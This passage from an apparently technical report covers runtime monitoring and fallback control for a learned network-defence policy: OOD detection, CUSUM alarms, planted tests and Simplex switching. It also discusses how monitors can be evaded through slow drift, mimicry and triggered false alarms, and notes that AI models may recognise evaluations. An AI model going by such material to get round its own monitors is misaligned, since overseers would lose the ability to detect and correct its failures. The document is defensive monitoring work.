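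OOD-RL-Bench helps show which faults are still hard to detect. Mittag and colleagues trained a policy to land a simulated spacecraft, then compared eight detectors on nine faults, with 20 test episodes for each. The table lists six of the faults, with a rough network equivalent added for each. The last column gives the share of normal steps that the detector with the highest AUROC would flag if the operator set it to catch 95% of faulty steps.

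| Fault in the spacecraft simulator | Rough network equivalent | Best AUROC | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some readings drop to zero | An alert source stops reporting | 0.998 | 0% |
| Readings lose their usual order and links | Software mixes up the alert records | 0.999 | 0% |
| A control sticks | The network repeats an old command | 0.919 | 51% |
| The effect of actions slowly changes | Isolation gradually takes longer | 0.869 | 49% |
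| Readings arrive late | The alert feed falls behind | 0.697 | 85% |
| One action has a different effect | Isolation works differently after an update | 0.636 | 88% |

The last two rows would worry a network operator most, since delays and commands with unexpected effects are common on real networks. The failure in the first row may also be much harder to detect on a network. A spacecraft's readings are rarely zero, but the invented company's alert counts often are, so a failed feed can look like a night without alerts. A simple program that checks whether each alert source has sent a regular test message would catch this more reliably than an OOD detector.

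The benchmark also exposed a flaw in how researchers had tested detectors. Many compared scores after a fault with scores from earlier in the same episode, but some scores rise over an episode even when nothing is wrong. When Mittag and colleagues instead compared each faulty step with the same step in a normal episode, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539. A company could make the same mistake by comparing a monitor's scores during a Monday morning fault with its scores from Sunday night, rather than from other Monday mornings.

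In November 2026 the same team published a new detector, in Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. It uses one model to predict the next state and another to work backwards from the next state to the previous one:

i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

Here q_f and q_r are the probability densities that the forward and backward models give to what happened. Some normal transitions are hard to predict in either direction, and the subtraction was meant to cancel that shared difficulty. The detector then measures how far i is from its usual value at that point in an episode and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

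Its average AUROC across six simulated environments was 0.958, the highest of 15 detectors, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. Removing the backward model didn't significantly change AUROC, and alarms came about two steps sooner, so the team recommends using only the forward model. The gains came from including the action, comparing each step with the same point in normal episodes, and averaging over time. An operator could apply all three to a network monitor.

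The 0.958 covers only four faults: noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in readings and a stuck control. The team could not scale the severity of the other five properly in all six environments. Those five include late readings and actions with changed effects, the hardest faults in the July benchmark, which the team excluded from four environments each. Where the team did test them, the new detector reached an AUROC of only about 0.68 on late readings in two environments, and no detector exceeded 0.65 on changed action effects in one environment.

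### Setting the alarm threshold

An operator can't choose an alarm threshold from a detector's AUROC, even a good one. In the November study, Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores on normal data, so about 5% of normal steps raised an alarm. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but at 2,880 steps a day, the invented company would get about 144 false alarms daily.

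Setting the threshold at the highest score seen on normal data causes the opposite problem of late alarms. PEDM used that rule in the July benchmark and had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors, but it took an average of 272 of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm. At the company's pace, 272 steps take more than two hours. With the 95th-percentile rule in November, PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps, but the mix of faults and environments was different.

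Munn and colleagues used a stricter rule on a physical humanoid robot. They trained the monitor in a simulator, then set its thresholds using three one-minute runs of normal operation on the real machine. The monitor raised an alarm when one sensor's score exceeded its normal maximum by five standard deviations, or when the average score exceeded its maximum by three. Together with a simple check for readings outside their normal range, it caught 56 of 63 deliberately abnormal runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs, during a run that lasted ten minutes. That is encouraging for a robot that works in short sessions, but a network defender runs continuously.

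The invented company should therefore start from the number of alarms its analysts can investigate. One false alarm a week is one in 20,160 steps. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the company would need about 60,000 normal steps, or three weeks, without an alarm, by the 3/n rule used earlier for wrong containments. This calculation assumes that alarms are independent and that the network does not change.

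The monitor could also require several alarms in a row. If 5% of normal steps raise an alarm independently, three in a row would occur only about 0.36 times a day, and waiting for the third would add one minute of delay. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because one unusual event can raise the score for many steps. A detector that averages over 20 steps makes this worse, because neighbouring scores share 19 of their 20 values.

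Once the alarm rate is acceptable, the company still has to test what the monitor detects. It can do this on a cyber range by delaying the alert feed, adding a host, swapping two columns in the alert table or making isolation commands fail. With a threshold that gives one false alarm a week, the monitor may miss most of these changes.

### Unfamiliar and harmful events

Security researchers have long looked for attacks by searching for unusual activity. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) described this as a popular strategy in intrusion detection research. An OOD monitor uses similar mathematics to detect when the policy's training no longer applies, so an alarm can be correct even if there is no attacker.

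A sudden change in how a spacecraft or robot responds usually means that something has gone wrong, but a company network changes every working day as people install software, replace laptops and connect new suppliers. Suppose a company makes one harmless change a day that triggers the monitor and has one real intrusion a year. Even if the monitor catches every intrusion, only one alarm in 366 will involve an intruder.

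The other 365 alarms may still be useful. New payroll software may produce alerts that the policy misreads, and the company would want to know before the policy isolates the payroll server. But the policy may also handle the new software well. The company can test this by introducing typical changes on a cyber range and checking whether the policy makes more mistakes when the monitor's score is high. If it doesn't, the alarms only interrupt a defender that is working properly. Samaddar and colleagues showed that their alarms followed changes in the attacker, but they didn't measure how well the alarms predicted bad decisions.

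Harmful activity can also look familiar. An intruder who logs in with an employee's stolen password during office hours and opens the files that employee normally uses may produce no unusual transitions. Attackers have a reason to try techniques the policy wasn't trained against, but an attacker who knows about the monitor may imitate routine work instead to avoid detection.

Attackers can also exploit the monitor. If the company stops the policy at every alarm, an intruder could force it to do so by generating strange but harmless traffic. The company should test how easily an ordinary office machine can set off the monitor, and treat repeated alarms from the same machine as suspicious.

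Updating the monitor gives intruders another opening. Unless the company adds recent activity to the monitor's record of normal behaviour, every new laptop will keep causing alarms. If it adds that activity automatically, the activity of any intruder already present will be recorded as normal, and a patient intruder can do a little more each week without causing an alarm. It would be safer for an analyst to link each unfamiliar pattern to a known change, such as a software installation, before adding it. The company shouldn't switch the monitor off during planned maintenance, because an intruder could act during those hours.

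## Detecting harmful behaviour from actions and their results

A policy can do harm even when its inputs look familiar, so the operator also has to monitor its actions and their results. The statistical methods for this come from factory quality control, and much of the work on their limits comes from medicine. The security evidence comes from tests of ordinary products, some of them on production networks. None of the studies below monitored a learned policy on a production network.

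### The signals, in order of arrival

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rate and mix of actions | Seconds | Far more isolations than usual, or servers isolated instead of office machines |
| Repeated actions on one host | Minutes | A loop of isolating, reconnecting and isolating again |
| Disagreement with a simple reference policy | About an hour, once there are enough decisions to compare | A change in the policy's behaviour that the alerts don't explain |
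| Service outages after an action | Minutes to hours | Damage to something other users depend on |
| User complaints | Minutes to days | Wrong containments of machines people are using |
| Analysts' verdicts | Hours to weeks | Whether a containment was right |

The mix of actions matters because two isolations a day are normal at the invented company, but isolating two servers is not. Repeated actions are a sign of trouble even when each looks reasonable by itself, as with FOE-Dreamer's isolations and reboots. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) developed robot monitors that flag inconsistent behaviour and a lack of progress without needing examples of failure to learn from.

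The reference policy can be a single rule, such as isolating any host on which two security products raise alerts. The rule doesn't have to be good, because the company is looking for a change in how often the agent disagrees with it. The company has to compare the agent's decisions with the rule's case by case. *STRAL* (2026) replayed recorded alerts through a screening program that adapts to new data and through a frozen copy of it. In the main test, the adapted program found more of the important alerts in total, but it also missed some that the frozen copy had caught, which the overall score didn't show.

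To detect outages, the company could send a test email and open the payroll login page every minute, then look for failures in the five minutes after an isolation. If these tests fail by chance once a day, the probability of a chance failure in that window is about 0.35%. With two isolations a day, this would happen about once every 144 days, which is rare enough to investigate each case.

Complaints are less reliable because a lack of them is poor evidence that everything is fine. A workshop participant told the US standards agency NIST (2026) that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, or answer only when they are unhappy. A complaint is still good evidence of a problem.

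### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

A fixed daily limit works badly for small, lasting changes. If the company's policy normally isolates two hosts a day, a limit low enough to catch a rise to four would often go off by chance. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence over several days instead:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is today's number of isolated hosts, m is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit, h. On a normal day, x_t is usually below m + k, so S_t falls towards zero. Resetting negative sums to zero stops a long quiet period from offsetting a later rise.

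Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, recommends setting k to half the rise that the operator wants to detect. To detect a doubling from two to four, the company would use m = 2 and k = 1. (The version for counts gives 0.89, but 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.) With h = 5, a bad week might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
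| Hosts isolated | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The alarm comes on day 7. A simple limit of six isolations a day would also have caught this, but it would raise a false alarm about once every 60 normal days. The CUSUM also estimates when the change began, which is the day after the sum was last zero. Here that is day 5, so analysts should start with the 15 isolations since then.

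The choice of h trades delay against false alarms. These are the averages if isolations occur independently at a steady rate:

| h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 188 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 412 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 894 | 7.2 |

Raising the alarm threshold h by one point adds about a day of delay and more than doubles the time between false alarms, which is worthwhile up to a limit. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. With h = 5, the monitor takes 19 days on average to detect a rise from two isolations a day to three.

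Real isolations tend to cluster, because one bad software update can affect several machines over several days. In an example by Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive values cut the average time between false alarms from 200 steps to 38. The company can reduce the extra false alarms by subtracting each day's forecast from the actual value.

Occasional extreme values can also cause too many false alarms. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) set alarm limits for a wireless network monitor using a formula based on the data's variance. The limits met their false-alarm target in 113 of 135 configurations, but in the worst case false alarms were five times as frequent as intended. A correction for extreme values brought false alarms closer to the target but lengthened the detection delay by a median factor of 1.22.

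A daily CUSUM is too slow to catch a policy that isolates 12 machines in one morning. Bourazas notes that operators often run a simple limit alongside a CUSUM to catch large jumps, and the company could apply one every hour. It should also run a second CUSUM for falls in the count, because a policy that stops acting may be ignoring attacks. This second test is weak at a normal rate of two isolations a day, because with the same k and h it would take six days to detect even a policy that had stopped completely.

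Improving the signal a detector monitors may help more than improving its formula. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM to find the point at which a language model starts making things up. A learned version detected this two to three times as fast as a standard one at the same false-alarm rate, mostly because it scored each word better. But at low false-alarm rates, it still didn't catch most onsets at the first opportunity, and detected them later or not at all.

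### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the company's policy misbehaves on one day in 200. A monitor that judges each day separately raises an alarm on 90% of the bad days and 5% of the good ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

(0.005 × 0.9) / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 8%

That comes to about 18 false alarms a year and fewer than two real ones. Improving detection from 90% to 100% barely changes this, because good days are so much more common than bad ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%.

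Adding up evidence over several days helps if the fault lasts. If a lasting fault begins once every two years and the CUSUM gives a false alarm every 412 days, about 36% of its alarms will be real.

A second signal can also help. Suppose a monitor of service outages has the same error rates as the first monitor, and the company acts only when both raise an alarm on the same day. If their errors are independent, 62% of these joint alarms are real, but the company catches only 81% of the bad days. The company could start a quick check after a single alarm and save stronger measures for joint alarms.

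Analysts who receive mostly false alarms have a strong incentive to silence them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that people add exceptions to detection rules to suppress false positives, and that these exceptions accumulate and persist. Exceptions could build up in a policy's monitor in the same way, so each one should have an owner and an expiry date, as with the list of protected hosts.

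### How a containment hides its own mistakes

All of this depends on knowing which actions were wrong, and a containment action removes some of the evidence. If the company isolates a compromised machine early enough, the intruder does nothing more on it, and the machine can then look the same as a healthy one that was isolated.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Recorded outcomes depend partly on earlier decisions, so a system judged only on those outcomes can look better or worse than it is. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in lending, where a bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted.

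An isolated computer is easier to assess than a jailed defendant, because analysts can still examine its disk and memory. But shutting the computer down erases its memory, and reinstalling its software can destroy almost all the other evidence. The company should therefore have the gateway save this evidence first.

Some cases will still be unclear. Suppose the policy isolates 100 hosts, of which 80 are compromised, so its true precision is 80%. Analysts find proof of an attack on 40, find a harmless explanation for 15, and can't decide about the other 45. The measured precision is 40% if the company counts unclear cases as mistakes, 73% if it leaves them out, and 85% if it counts them as correct. Interpreting any precision figure, including Microsoft's 99%, therefore requires knowing how unclear cases were counted.

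*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulates a program that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for the patients at high risk. If the appointment keeps a patient well, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm to a monitor.

They made the program's predictions less accurate after 500 patients and compared how quickly several CUSUM monitors detected the change. A simple monitor that ignored the doctors' response was the fastest when accuracy fell for all patients, but among the slowest in other cases. It was fast partly because the program's measured accuracy had already dropped when doctors started using it. An operator who tested such a monitor only on the first kind of failure could easily think it was excellent.

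This can get worse the more closely people follow a program's advice. In an earlier simulation study, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) investigated how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. A policy with direct control is an extreme case, because every isolation it orders goes ahead unless an action limit or a person stops it.

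Randomisation can recover some of the missing outcomes. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers AI designs in which one component decides which of another's proposals to carry out. If that component wrongly rejects a proposal, nobody sees the outcome, so the error goes uncorrected. To address this, the paper recommends giving every proposal a minimum chance of being carried out.

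With a containment policy, this would sometimes leave a suspicious machine connected, as would randomising actions to improve the logs. The benefit is also uncertain. In the hospital simulation, assigning follow-up appointments partly at random sped up the detection of errors about patients who got one, but slowed it for patients who didn't, because there were fewer of those patients to learn from.

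### Late verdicts and missed attacks

Verdicts are also slow to arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier that gradually became less accurate, with an alarm set to go off when its precision fell by more than 5%. When the true outcomes arrived immediately, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With a week's delay, it went off several steps late, and with a month's delay, it never went off during the simulation, which covered about 34 days.

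Suppose the invented company's policy starts isolating two healthy hosts a day in addition to its usual two. The CUSUM on raw counts would raise an alarm after about six days. A CUSUM on confirmed mistakes alone could be more sensitive, but if verdicts take two weeks, the policy would have isolated about 28 healthy hosts before the first verdict arrived. The company needs both, because the raw count gives an earlier warning but also rises during a real attack, and the confirmed count shows whether the policy is at fault.

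If the policy waits when it should act, analysts may never get a verdict on whether that was a mistake. Nobody loses access to a computer, so nobody complains. The number of isolations looks normal, and no service fails until the attacker chooses to break something.

The first sign of an intrusion may come from the attacker or an outsider. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The victim found the first evidence itself in only 52% of cases. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before they were discovered, or 122 days in espionage cases. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found.

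By then, the records needed to judge the policy may be gone. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days in organisations that kept logs for 90 days. The company should keep the policy's observations and decisions for much longer than that. At 2,880 steps a day for 40 hosts, storage would cost very little. When an intrusion is discovered, analysts can then find every step at which the policy could have stopped it.

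### Random review

The company can look for missed attacks by reviewing a random sample of the policy's decisions to wait. It can also review every isolation, since there are only two a day. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* claims that security teams miss about 1% of real threats because they close most alerts automatically and investigate only those that look important. Intezer has a commercial interest in teams examining more alerts, but a team that works this way gets no information about the threats it misses.

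Suppose the policy ignores 500 alerts a day and analysts have time to review ten. If one ignored alert in 10,000 belongs to a real attack, a random sample of ten a day will include one every 1,000 days on average. It is better to review a larger share of the cases most likely to be wrong. If the reference policy would have isolated a host in 20 of the 500 cases, analysts could review five of those 20 and five of the other 480. To estimate the total number of misses, they would count each miss found in the small group as four and each one in the large group as 96. They should keep reviewing the large group because it contains any attacks that both policies ignore.

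Reviewers should judge each case before they learn what the policy did, or they may just agree with it. They should also keep known outcomes separate from their own judgements. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for cardiac arrest patients, where treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. It uses ordinary accuracy measures when the outcome is known, and otherwise uses experts' judgements of what would have happened. A company could similarly report proven and probable mistakes as two figures.

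Review alone can't measure how often the policy misses attacks. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), about 100 true cases are enough to estimate a detector's sensitivity to within 8.5 percentage points if the true sensitivity is around 85%. If random review finds one case every 1,000 days, finding 100 would take more than 270 years.

### Planted attacks and planted harmless events

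The company can collect cases much faster by creating them itself. In a planted attack, a tester runs a harmless program that imitates an attacker's technique on the live network. Two a week would give 100 cases in a year, all with a known answer. The company can check whether the sensors recorded the attack, whether they raised an alert, whether the policy acted on it, and whether the isolation took effect.

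Production results suggest that many failures would occur before the policy is involved. The security company Picus analyses simulated attacks that its customers run on their live networks. eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (2026) reports that, in Picus's 2026 results, customers' systems logged 58% of the simulated activity but raised alerts for only 14%. Once the simulated attacker had logged in, defences prevented 37% of its actions. SecurityBrief adds that they prevented 7% of attempts to copy data out.

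The figures come from a vendor and concern ordinary security products, but they matter for a learned policy that reads only alerts. In most of these tests, such a policy would have had nothing to react to, and retraining it would not help. Picus advises customers to check that their log sources are working and that simulated attacks produce usable alerts.

Planted attacks cover only the techniques that testers think of, and an agent may learn to recognise them. NIST notes that some AI models can detect when they are being evaluated, which is mainly a concern for language-model agents. A small policy that keeps learning could also come to recognise the tests by an accidental feature. The company should therefore vary the time, machine and technique, and leave the tests out of any training data. It should also subtract the isolations caused by the tests from its CUSUM counts.

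Planted harmless events test for the opposite mistake, which is isolating a machine unnecessarily. An administrator could run a scripted health check, start a backup at an unusual hour or install new software on several laptops at once. Any isolation these events trigger is wrong, so analysts don't have to work out what the machine would have done if left connected. If the policy isolates no machines in 60 such events, its error rate on similar events is below 5% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule.

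Vendors' products make mistakes in tests like these. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs public evaluations of security products. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that one test in a recent round consisted entirely of harmless activity, and that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. After an earlier round with 19 vendors, the head of the evaluations told CyberScoop that some products had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

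MITRE had to drop another test because it was too hard to tell legitimate administrative work from the attack. A company could have the same difficulty, so before planting an event, it should write down what the policy ought to do and leave out cases on which its analysts disagree.

### Attackers who change things slowly

An attacker who can influence the policy's inputs may be able to make its behaviour worse in steps too small to set off an alarm. CUSUM detects small, lasting changes well, but the allowance k cancels out the smallest. At the invented company, if the average rose from two isolations a day to 2.9, the CUSUM total would not climb steadily, because the average would still be below m + k. Chance variation would eventually cause an alarm, but that could take a long time. In a table published by the statistics software company SAS, a CUSUM with typical settings takes an average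 of about ten days to detect a rise of one standard deviation, and 142 days to detect a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation.

Updating the baseline makes this worse. If the company recalculates m every month from recent data, the number of hosts the policy isolates per day could rise by 0.5 each month and reach eight after a year, without ever being far above the latest baseline.

Limits that adjust themselves have the same weakness, because they can move with the agents if the agents get worse slowly enough. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) monitors groups of software agents with a CUSUM whose limit is meant to move so that false alarms stay at a chosen rate. The published update rule also appears to have a sign error. It raises the limit after every step without an alarm, so a monitor that uses it could almost never go off.

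The company should keep one baseline fixed from the time it approved the policy, and have a person explain any lasting departure from it. It can also run a second, slower CUSUM with a smaller allowance. In the SAS table, halving the allowance k and raising the threshold h from 5 to 8 detects the quarter-deviation rise in 84 days instead of 142, but gives a false alarm every 737 days instead of every 931. Planted tests are also useful because their correct answers don't drift with the data. If the policy isolated a machine in response to an imitation attack in January but ignores the same attack in June, the tests reveal a change even if it happened gradually.

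### Monitors that fail with the policy

When a broken alert feed makes the policy wait, monitors that are working properly can still miss the failure. The number of isolations is low, as it would be on a quiet day. The reference policy reads the same feed, so it also waits, and a comparison of the two policies shows no difference. Analysts have no ignored alerts to review.

A shared feed also makes the calculation for joint alarms unreliable. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of the policy's failures. If their misses are independent, only 1% of failures get past both. But if half of each monitor's misses come from faults in a feed they share, about 5.3% get past both, and adding a third monitor on the same feed would hardly help.

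Some monitors read the internal activity of the policy's neural network. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this activity to estimate how far a robot has got with its task, and flags runs that fall behind. The method needs only successful runs for training and is at least five times as fast as monitoring with a separate large model. On real tasks it achieved an AUROC of 0.78. That is useful as an early signal, but the estimate depends on the same inputs as the policy, so a bad input can mislead both.

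At least one monitor should therefore use different data, such as service tests, help-desk tickets or the firewall's own connection records. Like the rollback controls, it should run on a machine and an account that the policy can't restrict. The policy's actions can also cut off a monitor, as happened on the Swedish range. Regular test messages from each alert source can check that the feed is working, and they also help where OOD detectors are weak.

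A separate monitor can't detect activity that nothing records. Kutscher reports that espionage groups target routers and VPN devices, which usually can't run standard security sensors. An intruder there may be invisible to the policy and to every monitor that relies on those sensors. Mandiant recommends sending these devices' logs to central storage, where a monitor could read them even if the policy doesn't.

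## Switching to a fallback and undoing earlier actions

An alarm is useful only if something better can take over from the policy. The fallback could be a fixed playbook, a simpler policy, a safe action, no action or a person. The fallback controls only what happens after the switch, so the operator also needs a way to undo earlier containment actions.

The evidence on fallbacks for network defence comes from simulators and cyber ranges. The theory of switching to a fallback comes from work on machines such as robots and aircraft, and the advice on undoing containment actions is based on analysis rather than measurement. None of the studies below tested a learned policy's fallback on a production network.

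### What can take over

| Fallback | Cost during a real attack | Cost during a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed playbook | It misses attacks that its authors didn't foresee | It makes wrong containments of its own |
| Simpler policy | It may misread the same alerts that misled the first policy | Usually small, if the policy has a good record |
| Safe action, such as isolating the servers | The intruder keeps any office machines already taken | Everybody loses the servers |
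| No action | The attack continues unopposed | None, apart from isolations already in place |
| A person | The attack continues until somebody responds | An interruption, perhaps at 3 a.m. |

A playbook can outperform learned policies or do worse than taking no action. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* reports examples of both in the simulator from the fourth CAGE challenge. In the published results of that challenge, the best entry was a carefully engineered set of rules that averaged −113, ahead of the best learned entry at −193. The study's own playbook was much cruder. It restored a machine to a clean copy whenever an alert reported a malicious process, and scored −8,124, compared with −6,792 for doing nothing. The study used a different setup, so its scores aren't comparable with the competition's. On the Swedish cyber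 range, the fixed rule also did worse than doing nothing against both attackers. An operator should therefore test the playbook against the do-nothing baseline as carefully as they test the policy.

A second policy helps most if its training covered the conditions that made the first one fail. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) changed the layout of a simulated network halfway through an episode. Specialised policies used one after the other did about as well as a single general policy if the switch came at the right moment. Choosing the wrong specialist can lead to a much lower score. One policy in the study scored −28.8 on a network of 10 hosts and −57.0 on a network of 11.

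Aircraft have a good safe action to fall back on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system that takes over with a predefined roll and pull. The nearest equivalent at the invented company would be to isolate all four servers. Under the company's reward, that is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack on them is above 25%, the same threshold as for a single host.

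An alarm about unfamiliar conditions is rarely that strong. In the earlier example with one harmless change a day and one intrusion a year, only one alarm in 366 involved an intruder. At that rate, waiting would lose an average of about 0.02 points per step, while isolating the servers would lose 2. The company should isolate the servers only when an alarm comes with separate evidence of an attack.

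People did best overall on the Swedish range, but they were already at their desks. A fallback that depends on a person needs something to cover the minutes or hours before that person responds. This temporary cover doesn't have to do everything the policy does, a point *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes about trusted controllers in general. The company could use a short playbook that calls an analyst and protects only the servers, accepting that office machines will be less protected until the analyst responds.

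Some robots now use large AI models to write or choose a fallback on the spot, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). That could help in situations no playbook covers. On a network, though, it would put a second unpredictable component in charge just after the first had failed, and an attacker might be able to influence the text the model reads.

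### Failing open and failing closed

The operator also has to decide what happens when a security component breaks. The component *fails open* if traffic then passes through unchecked, and *fails closed* if all traffic stops.

The invented company might let its mail scanner fail open, because a day without mail would stop most of its work and the office machines still have their own antivirus software. The filter in front of the backup server should fail closed. The company needs that server only at night, so blocking access to it for a few hours would disrupt little, but an intruder who deleted the backups would do irreversible damage.

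An attacker who can crash a component will exploit either setting. Crashing the mail scanner lets malicious attachments in, and crashing the backup filter every evening prevents new backups. The company should therefore investigate repeated crashes as a possible attack.

A containment agent can fail open and fail closed at the same time. Ordinary traffic doesn't pass through the agent, so if it crashes, traffic continues and the agent no longer contains new attacks. But the hosts it has already isolated remain cut off.

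### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the best-known design for switching between an untrusted controller and a trusted one. Engineers first proposed it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapted it for neural networks trained by RL.

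The design has a learned controller that performs well but comes with no guarantee, a simple trusted controller, and a decision module that applies the switching rule. Phan and colleagues use the example of a rover that must not hit anything. Its trusted controller does nothing but brake. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. At 4 metres per second, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 4 metres. As long as the nearest obstacle is further away than the stopping distance, braking will prevent a collision. The states in which this is true form the *recoverable region*, R.

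At every step:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state that would follow.
3. If that state is in R, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the decision module discards the action, and the trusted controller takes over.

The general definition requires that R contain no unsafe states and that the trusted controller keep the system in R from any starting state in R. If f(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s, the rule is to switch to the trusted controller whenever f(s, a) is outside R.

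The rover starts in R. Any action that the decision module accepts keeps it there, and if the module rejects an action, the trusted controller takes over and keeps it there. The rover therefore stays in R however bad the learned controller is.

Predictions are never exact, so engineers usually add a margin. If the decision module checks every half second, a rover moving at 4 metres per second covers 2 metres between checks. The module should therefore switch when an obstacle is 6 metres away. If the margin is too large, the trusted controller takes over when it isn't needed. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, reduce this problem for mobile robots by choosing among several trusted controllers, each with its own safe region.

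Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the trusted controller is safe. In one case study, their design prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

### Why the guarantee weakens on a network

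A rover can avoid hitting a stationary obstacle by stopping, but a network has no equivalent safe state because the attacker continues the attack after the defender stops. Disconnecting every machine would not be safe either, because nobody could work and malware already on a machine could still delete its files.

In the earlier model of a spreading attack, the recoverable region would be much smaller for a fallback that isolates hosts more slowly than the agent. When the attack doubles every 15 minutes, an agent that isolates 120 hosts an hour can recover from up to 43 compromised hosts. A playbook that isolates 30 an hour can recover from about 11, and an analyst who isolates 12 an hour can recover from four.

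A switch can therefore turn a winnable position into a losing one. If 20 hosts are compromised and a false alarm hands control from the agent to the analyst, who can handle only four, the attack will spread faster than the analyst can stop it. If the analyst also needs 15 minutes to start, the number of compromised hosts doubles in that time, so the limit falls from four to two. If the attack doubles twice as fast, the same analyst with the same delay can't recover from even one compromised host.

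The company wouldn't know the attack's speed in advance and couldn't count the compromised hosts. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers see the full state of the system. They note that a controller can often reconstruct missing information from its history, but this is prone to error. On a network, the same alerts could come from a state inside R or from one far outside it.

Hsain and Almuhammadi could calculate a recoverable region for their five-host network only because their simulation listed every move the attacker could make.

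Simplex should also let the operator replace the learned policy without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that one widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for this. A network operator could run into trouble if it has tested its playbook only in situations where version 7 of the policy tends to give up control, because version 8 may hand over the network in a very different condition.

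Other automated systems make this harder. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that when several controllers act independently, safety depends on how their decisions interact. At the invented company, the playbook might isolate a compromised mail server while a separate reliability program moves the mail service, along with the intruder's malware, to a healthy machine.

Simplex is still a sensible layout for a network defender, and *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) proposes a similar one for running communications networks. But as with action limits, Simplex's full guarantee covers only rules about the defender's own actions. For anything that depends on the attacker, the company has to measure how often switching helps.

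### Tests of alarms with a fallback

In their 13-computer simulation, Samaddar and colleagues also tested what to do after an alarm. Their defender had a separate policy for each attacker. When the monitor detected that the attacker had changed from Meander to B_line, the defender restored the affected machine to a known clean state, then switched to the B_line policy on the next step.

With this procedure, each of the 1,000 episodes contained zero to two unfamiliar transitions. When the researchers removed the restore step, the defender still changed policy, but the network kept entering states that were new to the monitor. This was probably because the B_line policy had never trained on a network that Meander had already partly taken over. A fallback policy may therefore need to start from a restored network.

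The result depended on having a policy ready for the new attacker. The study measured only how familiar the network looked. It didn't test whether the restore step changed the attacker's damage or the time users spent offline.

Restoring a machine takes it offline for several minutes in practice, according to *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, and it can destroy recent work and evidence. If the Meander monitor's rate of about three false alarms a week held at the invented company, automatic restoration would wipe a healthy machine about 150 times a year. It would be safer to isolate the machine, copy its disk and memory, and restore it only if analysts find signs of compromise.

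In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether OOD detection improves safety. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. They then made five changes, including a heavier box, a sphere in place of the box, and a box that moved by itself. The arm dropped the object from a dangerous height in 12 to 68 of every 100 episodes, depending on the change.

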